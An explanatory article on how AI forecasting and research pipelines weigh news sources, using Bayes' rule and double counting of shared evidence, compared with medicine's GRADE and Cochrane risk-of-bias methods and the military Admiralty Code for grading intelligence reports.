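# How AI forecasters and research agents weigh the quality of their sources

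## What it means to weigh a source, and where AI systems do it

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. In a retrieval-augmented system, a search supplies documents to a language model. A research agent plans its own searches, reads what it finds and writes a conclusion or a report. An AI forecaster, also built on a language model, gives probabilities for future events, usually after reading news. The documents these systems read vary greatly in quality, and include official statistics, newspaper articles, preprints, company blogs and copies of other documents. Source weighting is how much a given source changes a system's conclusion or probability. It happens even if nobody designed it, because a system that treats every page alike gives them all the same weight.

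Professions that depend on evidence have written rules for weighing it. Medicine uses GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence (how confident one can be that a body of studies gives the right estimate), and intelligence services grade sources and reports on their own scales. Holding an AI system to a similar standard requires knowing what correct weighting would be and where in the system it could happen.

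### One survey, many pages

On 4 December 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of American employment in November. Suppose someone asks an AI forecaster that afternoon how likely it is that employers really had fewer people on their payrolls than in October. The search returns PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), an Associated Press story which reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs and that revisions subtracted 78,000 jobs from the figures for the two previous months. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) and *November jobs report* (2026), on the site of the local Georgia television station 41NBC, also carry Associated Press reporting. Political Wire's blog post *Job Market Stalled in November* (2026) consists of two quotations from the Wall Street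 Journal's article on the same figures. The search also returns the bureau's official *Employment Situation News Release* (2026).

All five pages get the number of jobs from the same monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, so they amount to one source on that number. The survey is their evidence root, meaning the original observation, study or document from which one or more reports derive. A report's provenance is where it came from and who passed it on, in this case from the Bureau to a wire service to a television station. Double counting means treating reports that share an evidence root as if they were independent.

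Two articles can be more independent of each other on some claims than on others. The Associated Press put economists' expectation at 90,000, and the Journal, as Political Wire quotes it, put it at 86,000. The two newsrooms presumably used different polls, so on what economists expected, they are closer to two sources than to one.

A forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give the survey itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* puts the 90% confidence interval for a monthly change in employment at about plus or minus 122,000 jobs, and the Bureau's *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals* (2026) gives 122,300 for September. The interval for November therefore runs from a loss of about 128,000 jobs to a gain of about 116,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that employment really fell is about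 53% for a forecaster who knows nothing else. A forecaster who also knows that employment grew by an average of 48,000 jobs a month over the preceding year, a figure from the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, could reasonably go below 50%.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Relevance is how closely a document bears on the question. All five pages are highly relevant, and a fabricated article with the headline "Employers cut 600,000 jobs" would be too. Relevance is easy to measure because it can be judged from the question and the text alone.

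Authority is the standing of a publisher or author. It is often the only available clue to how far one can trust a report, but it can mislead. Newsroom America is a small site that restates official releases. Its *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wording, "essentially unchanged", while the better-known outlets reported that employers had cut jobs. Scripps News and 41NBC also reported that unemployment had fallen to 4%, though the Bureau wrote that the rate had changed little. Such small changes are rarely distinguishable from noise. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the Bureau counted only two statistically significant monthly changes in the national unemployment rate.

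Source reliability is how often what a source reports turns out to be true, and it can vary with the kind of claim. For example, the Bureau first estimated September's job growth at 29,000, then raised the figure to 60,000 a month later, after more employers had responded. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated tracker of the official numbers, records that the Bureau cut the figure to 3,000 with the November release. These revisions were routine. The Bureau labels its two most recent months preliminary because some employers have not yet responded. But a reader who treats a first estimate as exact will be wrong most months, even though the Bureau is an authoritative source.

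The strength of evidence for a claim is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The same evidence can therefore be strong for one claim and weak for another. The November release is almost conclusive evidence that the Bureau reported a decline, but almost no evidence that one occurred. Even a much larger reported loss can leave doubt. When the Bureau reported 92,000 lost jobs in an earlier month, the 90% interval ran from a loss of 214,000 to a gain of 30,300, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED Blog.

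Finally, truth is whether the claim is correct. Because a poor source can be right and good evidence can mislead, a single outcome is a bad test of how well a forecaster weighed the evidence. If the final count for November shows a gain of 40,000, the forecaster who said 53% based on the survey alone did nothing wrong, and a rival who said 2% on a hunch did not weigh the evidence better.

### Where the pipeline weighs sources, and where it loses them

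The usual design of an AI forecaster goes back to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that came near the accuracy of human competitors' combined forecasts. The models it used are long out of date, but Lu and Zhang (2026) adopted its sequence of steps in *The Corroboration Illusion* and called it representative of deployed systems.

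The system starts by writing search queries. Halawi and colleagues prompted the model in two ways, either to write queries directly or to break the question into sub-questions first. This step already involves some weighting, because the wording of a query limits which sources the search can return. For example, "November jobs report" brings up headlines, while "payroll survey confidence interval" might bring up the Technical Note.

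For each query, the system then takes the ten articles that each of two news search services ranks highest. The researchers chose these services from five candidates by having a model score the relevance of the results each returned. They also kept a list of approved news sites for links in a question's background text, but they did this to get reliable publication dates, so that the system would not see articles published after the forecast date.

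Next, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, read the title and first 250 words of each article and rated its relevance to the question from 1 to 6. The system discarded every article rated 3 or below. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to consider who published the article, how the writer knows what it reports, or whether it repeats another article. In the jobs case, such a filter would pass all five pages. It might well drop the Technical Note, which contains no November figure and explains the margin of error far past the first 250 words.

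A model then condenses each surviving article to at most 100 words, under an instruction to keep details that would help with the forecast. This step can remove most of the remaining information about the source. A summary may keep "according to the Labor Department", but the prompt doesn't require it, and a phrase like "the Associated Press reports" is an obvious cut. No step merges articles that rest on the same evidence, so five pages about one survey can become five short paragraphs that agree with one another.

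Explicit weighing happens only in the reasoning step. The forecasting model receives the question and the fifteen most relevant summaries, lists reasons for "no" and for "yes", rates the strength of each reason, combines them into a first probability, and checks it for overconfidence and against base rates. The model is rating reasons, and it can learn who stands behind each one only from the summaries. Even when a summary names the source, the name may have no effect. Lu and Zhang attached the names of different publishers, from major wire services to obscure sites, to the same fabricated articles, and the forecasts of the small open model they tested moved by almost the same amount whichever name was used.

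Finally, the system combines six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on forecasting. It averages them, giving half weight to the forecast furthest from the median. Averaging reduces the effect of random reasoning errors in individual forecasts, but it cannot correct an error in an article that all six rely on.

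A research agent repeats similar steps in a loop, so it has more chances to weigh its sources. It must choose which result to open, whether to trace a news story back to the original document, and when to stop looking. It can go from the PBS page to the Bureau's release, and from there to the margin of error. Whether agents in use do this has to be tested.

### Bayes' rule for reports

Probability theory supplies a standard for how far a report ought to move a forecast. In its odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

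odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is a precise measure of the strength of evidence. It is the probability of getting a report if the event happened, divided by the probability of getting it if the event didn't happen. For the November payroll figure and the claim that employment fell, the ratio is about 53 to 47, or 1.1, so the figure barely changes the probability that employment fell.

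Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A more informative source reports the event 80% of the time when it happened and 20% of the time when it did not, a likelihood ratio of 4. One report from this source raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If two more sources with the same error rates also report the event, and their mistakes are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4 again, bringing them to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

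If the second and third reports are instead copies of the first, the probability stays at 31%. Once the first report exists, its copies are equally likely to appear whether it is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The chance that three independent sources all raise the same false alarm is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% for one source and its two copies.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Brier penalty if the event does not happen | Brier penalty if it happens |
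|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| One report, or one report and two copies | 4 to 9 | 31% | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% | 0.77 | 0.02 |

The example also shows how reliability differs from strength. When the event has a prior of 10%, this source's reports of it are true only 31% of the time. When the prior is 50%, the same error rates make its reports true 80% of the time. A track record on ordinary news therefore does not carry over to reports of rare events, even if the reporter is just as careful. If the source looked into the matter and did not report the event, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 over 0.8, or one quarter, and the probability drops from 10% to under 3%. A search engine returns only reports that somebody wrote, so a system has to check for itself whether a source looked into an event and did not report it.

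In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the 80% and the 20% from the source's track record, from the method behind the report or, if neither is available, from the source's authority.

### What wrong weights cost

The penalties in the table are Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

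Calibration is a narrower property: how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them occur. A forecaster can be calibrated but of little use, for instance by giving every question the same long-run average. Unlike a calibration measure, the Brier score penalises this.

On 914 test questions, the system of Halawi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). GPT-4 with the same reasoning prompts scored 0.206 without news and 0.186 with it, so filtering articles for relevance alone, without regard to publisher, already helped considerably. The system was well calibrated but tended towards underconfidence, and in one of its misses it gave too little weight to its sources. On November 30, 2023, it was asked whether the congressman Kevin McCarthy would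 resign by the end of the day. It answered 20%, although it had articles from that day stating that he had made no official announcement of a resignation, while the crowd was at 1%.

How much does double counting cost on average? Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use a convenient identity. If the correct probability given the evidence is b and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is

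b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The b(1 − b) term is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and the squared distance is the penalty for misjudging the evidence. For one report and two copies, b is 0.31, and a forecaster who gives that probability can expect a score of 0.21. One who mistakes the copies for independent reports and says 88% can expect 0.54, which is far worse than the 0.26 expected from ignoring all three reports and staying at 10%. Treating three independent reports as copies also adds 0.32 to the expected score, so always discounting agreement would not solve the problem.

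### Sources that are neither independent nor copies

Most real sources fall somewhere between these cases. Two reporters may talk to different officials who attended the same briefing. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information, and an earlier paper had already put limits on what such sources can be worth together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones. When every source's error follows a normal distribution with the same variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

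k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance by k, but with correlated errors the variance of the average is larger by the factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ, and the effective number of sources shrinks by that same factor. With ρ = 0 the k sources count in full, and with ρ = 1 they count as one. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many more arrive, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

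The formula assumes numerical estimates with normal errors, but news reports are more often of the yes-or-no kind. For those it is an approximation, and in the one comparison available its results are slightly too high. Shao and colleagues computed exact weights for three agreeing reports that are each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36. Each extra report also adds much less than the one before. At 0.3, the second adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much as the first.

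For the three sources in the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 would make them worth roughly 1.5 independent reports and put the probability near 47%, perhaps a little lower because the formula tends to overestimate. The hard part is finding the correlation, ρ, which has to be inferred from provenance, such as who spoke to whom, which article credits which agency, and whether two studies used the same data. If the summaries omit those details, the forecasting model cannot determine whether three agreeing paragraphs justify 31%, 47% or 88%.

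## How medicine grades evidence: GRADE and Cochrane methods

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is medicine's system for rating the certainty of evidence. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network of researchers who publish systematic reviews, in which they collect and assess all the studies they can find on one question. Cochrane sets out its methods in a Handbook, which covers GRADE in the chapter *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 a group that includes several of GRADE's developers published a simpler version, Core GRADE, as a series in the BMJ. According to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), they did so because two decades of separate papers had left users with outdated, poorly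 organised guidance.

A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence about one outcome, not to a journal, a website or even a single study. Reviewers using GRADE assess how researchers produced the evidence. They give little weight to authority, in the previous section's sense, and never consider a publisher's prestige.

### The question and the starting level

Reviewers first define the question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, as Guyatt (2025) explains in *Core GRADE 1*. In Schünemann and colleagues' example, a review of compression stockings, the population is people on flights of more than six hours, the intervention is wearing the stockings, the comparison is going without them, and the outcomes range from swollen legs to death. Reviewers should choose the outcomes for the summary table, at most seven, while planning the review. An important outcome stays in the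 table even if no study has data on it, so readers can see the gap in the evidence.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at High and evidence from observational studies starts at Low, because observational studies are more open to confounding. In ordinary care, doctors and patients choose treatments partly based on how ill the patient is, which also affects how the patient fares. Random assignment breaks that link. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, another chapter of the Handbook, that the groups then have the same prognosis on average, whether or not anyone has measured the factors that determine it. In observational studies, researchers can adjust only for the factors they measured.

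### Reasons to rate down

Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but the rating can't go below Very low.

Risk of bias means flaws in a study's design or conduct that could push its result away from the truth. Schünemann and colleagues cite surgery for a slipped disc in the lower back. The evidence on symptoms after a year or more came from one trial, which did not properly conceal the next patient's assignment from the people enrolling patients. The surgeon also rated the outcome crudely, knowing who had had the operation. These flaws lowered the evidence's rating by two levels.

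Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between study results. If reviewers can explain the disagreement, they may split the question and rate the evidence for each group separately. For example, surgery to clear a neck artery helps patients who have symptoms and a severely narrowed artery, but appears to harm those with no symptoms and little narrowing, so one pooled rating would be misleading for both groups.

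Indirectness is a gap between what researchers studied and what the reviewers want to know. The trials may have enrolled mostly people with diabetes when the question is about everyone with heart disease, or measured a laboratory value when patients care about survival. (Safety researchers face a similar gap when they test one AI model and draw conclusions about another.)

Imprecision is the statistical uncertainty that comes from too few participants or events. A common rough guide is to consider rating down the evidence if the 95% confidence interval reaches a risk ratio below 0.75 or above 1.25, since it then includes an appreciable benefit or harm. What counts as imprecise also depends on the claim, because an interval can be narrow enough to show that a drug has some benefit but too wide to show that the benefit is large enough to matter. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues,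 2025) therefore addresses imprecision together with the choice of what the rating is about.

Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors leave unwelcome results unpublished, and GRADE takes account of it even though a search cannot find the missing results. Fourteen trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large apparent benefits, but they had only 1,432 patients in total, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them. For these reasons, Schünemann and colleagues suspect that other trials had unfavourable results and were not published.

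### Reasons to rate up

Observational evidence starts at Low but can also be rated higher, for example when the effect is large. In observational studies, the odds of a head injury were about 0.31 times as high for cyclists who wore helmets as for those who did not. No obvious bias could produce a difference of that size, so the evidence moves from Low to Moderate.

A relationship between dose and response also strengthens observational evidence. Observational studies of the painkiller rofecoxib found a risk ratio for cardiovascular events of 1.33 at doses below 25 mg a day and 2.19 at higher doses. This pattern is harder to attribute to any other differences between patients who took the drug and those who did not, because those differences would also have to vary with the dose.

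The remaining reason applies when every plausible bias would have weakened the finding. Studies covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in American for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones. The for-profit hospitals probably had healthier and better-insured patients, which should have lowered their death rates, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

The final rating is High, Moderate, Low or Very low. High means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and Low means that it may be substantially different. The rating is not the probability that a treatment works, since reviewers can have High certainty that a drug does nothing. An AI forecaster also can't put a grade straight into Bayes' rule, because GRADE's levels have no likelihood ratios attached. In the last Core GRADE paper, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues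 (2025) advise guideline panels to make strong recommendations, in general, only when certainty is High or Moderate.

### One outcome from start to finish

The stockings review included nine trials. Its summary table contains three outcomes with enough events or measurements to estimate an effect.

| Outcome | Participants (trials) | Estimated effect of stockings (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
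|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis without symptoms | 2,637 (9) | Risk 90% lower (74% to 96% lower) | High |
| Superficial vein thrombosis | 1,804 (8) | Risk 55% lower (82% lower to 13% higher) | Moderate |
| Leg swelling after the flight, scored 0 to 10 | 1,246 (6) | 4.7 points lower (4.5 to 4.9 lower) | Low |

The evidence on leg swelling comes from randomised trials, so it starts at High. The people who scored the swelling were not blinded, so they could know who had worn stockings, and their expectations could influence a score out of ten. The reviewers rated the evidence down one level for risk of bias, to Moderate. Nobody had validated the scale either, so a lower score might not mean a reduction in swelling that matters to travellers. The reviewers treated this as indirectness and rated down again, to Low. They recorded no concern about inconsistency or publication bias, and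 the confidence interval is very narrow, so the rating stayed at Low.

The swelling result is the least trustworthy of the three, although it looks the most secure on the statistics alone. Its interval spans less than half a point, while the interval for superficial vein thrombosis includes a small increase in risk. But if everyone who scores swelling expects the stockings to help, adding participants makes the average more precise without removing the bias. A system that ranked the three results by the width of their intervals would miss this bias and put the swelling result first.

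The example also shows why a grade cannot be assigned to a study or a publisher. All three ratings are based on the same nine trials, but certainty is High for one outcome and Low for another.

### Cochrane methods that come before the grade

A grade's reliability depends on the set of studies behind it. Cochrane reviewers therefore write a protocol before they start, and in 2011 Cochrane made explicit that the protocol should present the search methods. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) advises reviewers to use the protocol to plan which kinds of source they will use as well, such as journal articles, trial registers and regulators' files. A fixed plan keeps reviewers from stopping the search as soon as they like the answer. A research agent usually works differently, because each query can depend on what the last one returned. Cochrane also requires reviewers to check for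 corrections and retractions.

Another mandatory rule is meant to prevent double counting. Reviewers must group all reports of the same study and treat them as one unit, so a trial that appears in two journal articles and three conference abstracts counts once. The reviewers choose which report to take the results from and justify the choice, but they keep the others, which may contain details of the design that the main article leaves out.

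Working out which reports describe the same trial can take what Li and colleagues call "detective work", because the reports may not cite each other, may share no authors, and may give different numbers of participants. Reviewers compare registration numbers, sponsors, locations, doses, dates and baseline data, and write to the researchers if they are still unsure. The registration number is the most convenient clue because it identifies the trial wherever it appears, but news stories have no equivalent identifier.

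For each trial result they use, reviewers then assess the risk of bias, normally with RoB 2, the second version of Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. It covers five domains:

- the randomisation process
- deviations from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

In each domain, reviewers answer a set of signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". For the measurement domain, they consider whether the method was appropriate, whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received which treatment, and whether that knowledge could have influenced the assessment. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers can override if they give a reason. The overall judgment is at least as bad as the worst domain's,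 and it can be high risk if several domains have some concerns.

Each question is about a specific result, because the same flaw can matter for one outcome and not for another. An assessor who knows which passengers wore stockings can be influenced when scoring swelling, but that knowledge can hardly affect whether they record a death.

RoB 2 gives the researchers' standing a small role, but only in filling in a fact about method that the report omits. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a large trial that an experienced unit ran for regulators, where the report omits how the researchers concealed the treatment assignments. Reviewers may reasonably answer "probably yes" to the question about concealment.

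Reviewers carry these judgments into GRADE by looking across all the trials for an outcome. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that reviewers should usually rate down the certainty of the evidence if trials at high risk of bias dominate the pooled estimate. If there is substantial evidence from trials at low risk, reviewers compare its results with those of the high-risk trials. When the results are similar, they use all the trials without rating down, and when there is an important difference, they use only the low-risk trials. Guyatt and colleagues also warn against penalising one weakness twice, which can happen when a bias checklist includes items that GRADE handles under imprecision or indirectness.

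### How far trained people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. For example, *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings that different review teams gave the same physical therapy trials using Cochrane's original tool. The teams agreed 90% of the time on whether the researchers had concealed the assignments. Chance alone would have produced about 47%, so kappa was 0.82. For the blinding of participants and staff, kappa was −0.04. Concealment is largely a question of fact about the trial's procedure, while rating blinding also requires a judgment about whether a lack of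 it matters.

Cochrane redesigned the tool partly to make such judgments more systematic, but raters still disagree. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply RoB 2 to the main outcome of 70 trials. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall judgment and 0.45 for the randomisation process. For deviations from the intended treatment, it was only 0.04 in trials that assessed the effect of being assigned to that treatment. Because the worst domain determines the overall judgment, disagreement about one domain can be enough to make raters disagree overall.

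More specific instructions seem to help. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, followed four raters through a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, agreement between them (kappa) was −0.15. That exercise and writing instructions for answering the signalling questions in this particular review took the team about 40 hours. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 on the same five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven. The increase to 0.42 compares different trials, and practice may explain part of it. A kappa of 0.42 is also only moderate agreement, even though the raters had worked out the rules together.

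Agreement on GRADE itself appears to be better. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 25 trained raters to judge the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability between two raters rose from about 0.3 to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group. This gain is more informative than the scores themselves, which are not directly comparable with those for RoB 2 because the working group members are unusually expert users and the raters were judging whole bodies of evidence.

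Such disagreement limits what we can learn from testing a language model against expert ratings. If two experts often differ in their RoB 2 ratings, a model that differs from one of them is not necessarily wrong.

### Whether the grades predict anything

Raters can agree on a rating that is wrong. Under GRADE's older definitions, ratings could be checked against later studies because they were predictions about further research. High meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and Low meant that it was likely to change the estimate. Some reviews still use this wording, including *Evidence-based core information for health communication of tobacco control*. The newer definitions, which *Epidemiology, tumour characteristics, treatment and outcomes associated with spinal nerve sheath tumours* quotes from the GRADE Handbook, concern how far the estimate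 is from the true effect. That is closer to what a patient wants to know, but it is harder to test because nobody can observe the true effect directly.

The closest available check on a grade is whether the estimate holds up against later evidence. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) tested a version of GRADE used in American government reviews. They took outcomes for which Cochrane reviews had high-quality evidence and prepared 160 smaller or weaker bodies of evidence. Professional reviewers graded these, and the researchers checked whether each estimate agreed with the final estimate. Estimates with high grades held up less often than users of the grades expected, and those with low grades more often. The grades were also poor at separating stable estimates from unstable ones,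 scoring 0.56 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

In forecasting terms, the grades were badly calibrated and discriminated poorly. A system that learned to copy GRADE ratings perfectly would therefore not have learned how likely a finding is to hold up as more evidence accumulates. However, the test covered only questions on which good evidence eventually accumulated, and early results on those questions may have been more trustworthy than weak evidence in general.

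### Criticisms and replies

The agreement figures and the differences in review teams' rules both support the complaint that the method is subjective. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews with different thresholds for calling a whole study high-risk. One required a single high-risk item, another two of seven, and the third three of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and a higher threshold questionable, but they think nobody is likely to find the right one, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

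GRADE's defenders acknowledge that the ratings are judgments, but reply that reviewers make them openly, ideally with two people working independently before they agree on a rating, and record the reason for each change of level. Readers can then check the work. For instance, in the 2024 version of the stockings table, a footnote gives the risk of thrombosis for high-risk travellers as 30 per 1,000, while the table uses 20. Openness makes such errors and disagreements visible but does not remove them, and the cannabis review suggests that detailed rules do more than openness does to help raters agree.

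A letter in The BMJ, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, objects that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of examining them rigorously. Surveys confirm that misuse occurs. *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses* found that some reviews in leading urology and nephrology journals had graded individual studies, or all their studies together, instead of the evidence for each outcome. Minozzi (2022) found a similar error with RoB 2, which many reviewers applied once per trial. Among reviews with several primary outcomes, only 29% followed the guidance. Readers therefore can't be sure that a review labelled "GRADE" applied the method correctly.

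The low starting point for observational studies is disputed because randomised trials are often too small or too short to detect rare harms. Guyatt and colleagues accept an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000 within 30 days. Perforations almost never happen spontaneously in any given month, so the study provides High certainty even without a comparison group.

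Reviewers who want more flexibility can use ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, and start all evidence at High. But Schünemann and colleagues expect reviewers to lower the rating of non-randomised evidence by two levels for confounding in nearly every case, which returns it to Low, its usual starting level. ROBINS-I is also hard to use, and Guyatt and colleagues cite studies in which teams often applied it incorrectly.

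RoB 2 is also slow to use. Raters in the 2020 study needed an average of 28 minutes per trial outcome. At that rate, a review of nine trials with seven outcomes each would take one person about 29 hours, or two independent raters about 59 hours between them, before anyone began on the other four GRADE domains. In the cannabis review, the average fell from 168.5 minutes per trial to 41 once the team had written its instructions. The time required may help explain why only 60 of the 445 urology and nephrology reviews in the survey used GRADE.

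Core GRADE is partly a response to this burden. It lets reviewers classify each study as low or high risk of bias, and it favours ROBUST-RCT, a newer bias tool with six core items, over the more elaborate RoB 2, though it notes that experience with ROBUST-RCT is still limited. The burden also recurs whenever new studies appear. In November 2026 Cochrane announced its Handbook's first chapter on living systematic reviews, which reviewers keep updating as evidence comes in.

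## How intelligence analysts grade sources and reports

A Cochrane reviewer can usually read how researchers ran a trial, but an intelligence officer who receives an informant's report has no methods section to check and may have only hours to judge it. Intelligence services therefore grade the source's record and how well the report fits what they already know.

The best-known scheme is the Admiralty Code, also called the NATO system. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO's intelligence doctrine still uses it, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). A letter stands for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the labels that the US Army used:

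| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

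The Army called the second scale "accuracy", and in the version that Kelly and colleagues showed to analysts, level 1 is labeled "completely credible". They also quote an older NATO standard with fuller descriptions, in which an A source is "tried and trusted" and an E source "has proved unworthy of any confidence". An item rated 1 comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. An item rated 5 contradicts earlier information or differs markedly from the target's usual behavior.

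### Grading one report

Suppose a dockworker tells an intelligence service that a crew loaded missiles onto a freighter on Tuesday night. The service could check twenty of the worker's earlier reports, and sixteen were true. The grading code has no numerical thresholds, but "usually reliable" (B) seems right for the worker. The freighter was in port that night and its owner has carried weapons before, but nobody else has reported the loading, so the report is "probably true" (2). The service sends it to analysts with the grade B2.

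The next day a local newspaper carries the same story. If its reporter spoke to the same dockworker, both reports rely on one witness and the rating should stay at 2. A satellite photograph of missile crates on the quay would be independent evidence and could raise the rating to 1. If harbour records showed that the freighter had sailed on Monday, the rating would drop to 4 or 5, though the source would still be a B.

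The top credibility rating therefore depends on whether the sources are independent, which the grader may be unable to establish. For example, two services could be paying the same informant without knowing it. Samet also noted that a few sources may confirm one another on something highly improbable. Level 1 describes the kind of support an item has, while levels 2 to 5 describe how likely it is to be true, so an item rated 1 is not always more probable than one rated 2.

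An F for a source or a 6 for an item means that the grader has no basis for a judgment, not that the source or item is the worst on the scale. A first-time source gets an F even if it is honest, and an item gets a 6 if nobody can compare it with any known pattern. Software that converted the letters A to F into scores from 6 down to 1 would rank an unknown source below one known to be unreliable.

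### Why there are two ratings

With two ratings, an analyst can see whether doubt about a report comes from the person or from the content.

Bayes' rule gives another reason. Suppose the service's other information makes the shipment 40% likely, and the dockworker's report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Together they make the shipment 73% likely. But if the grader has already raised the credibility rating to the equivalent of 73% because of the worker's good record, and an analyst then applies the ratio of 4 again, the result is 91%, with the worker's record counted twice.

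The code's definitions probably don't allow this separation. The Army's manual, as Samet describes it, defined the second rating as the probability that the reported fact is true given all other available information, and treated the two ratings as independent. But when there is no other information, the best estimate of whether a report is true is how often its source has been right. Good sources should also produce more true reports, so a competent grader's two ratings should be somewhat correlated.

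### What graders do with the code

In practice, the letter and number ratings were very strongly correlated. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), as cited by Samet, examined reports from an Army field exercise and found that fewer than half had any ratings. Of the ratings officers gave, 87% paired a letter with the number at the same level (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

Some of this matching would happen by chance. If 80% of sources got a B and 80% of items got a 2, independent ratings would put 64% of reports in B2. The more serious problem is that a grade shared by three-quarters of reports hardly helps anyone choose between them. Irwin and Mandel have suggested that raters are comfortable giving a B2 because it lets them recommend a report without sounding overconfident.

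In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about one time in seven on reliability and about half the time on credibility. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions did not help. In the cannabis review, by contrast, written instructions seemed to improve agreement on RoB 2, but those raters had worked out the instructions themselves.

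### How readers interpret the ratings

Samet studied people who receive the grades, in this case 37 Army captains near the end of a course for military intelligence officers. They repeated the main tasks two weeks later. Samet excluded another twelve participants for incoherent answers, so the results may understate the confusion.

In one task, a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two ratings, and the captains used the remaining rating to estimate how likely each possible value of the missing one was. Ten of them treated the ratings as independent, as the manual prescribed. The other 27 expected the two to match. They also seem to have read F as a bad sign. When the source had an F, they gave the item, on average, a 21% chance of having a 5 and a 9% chance of having a 1. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

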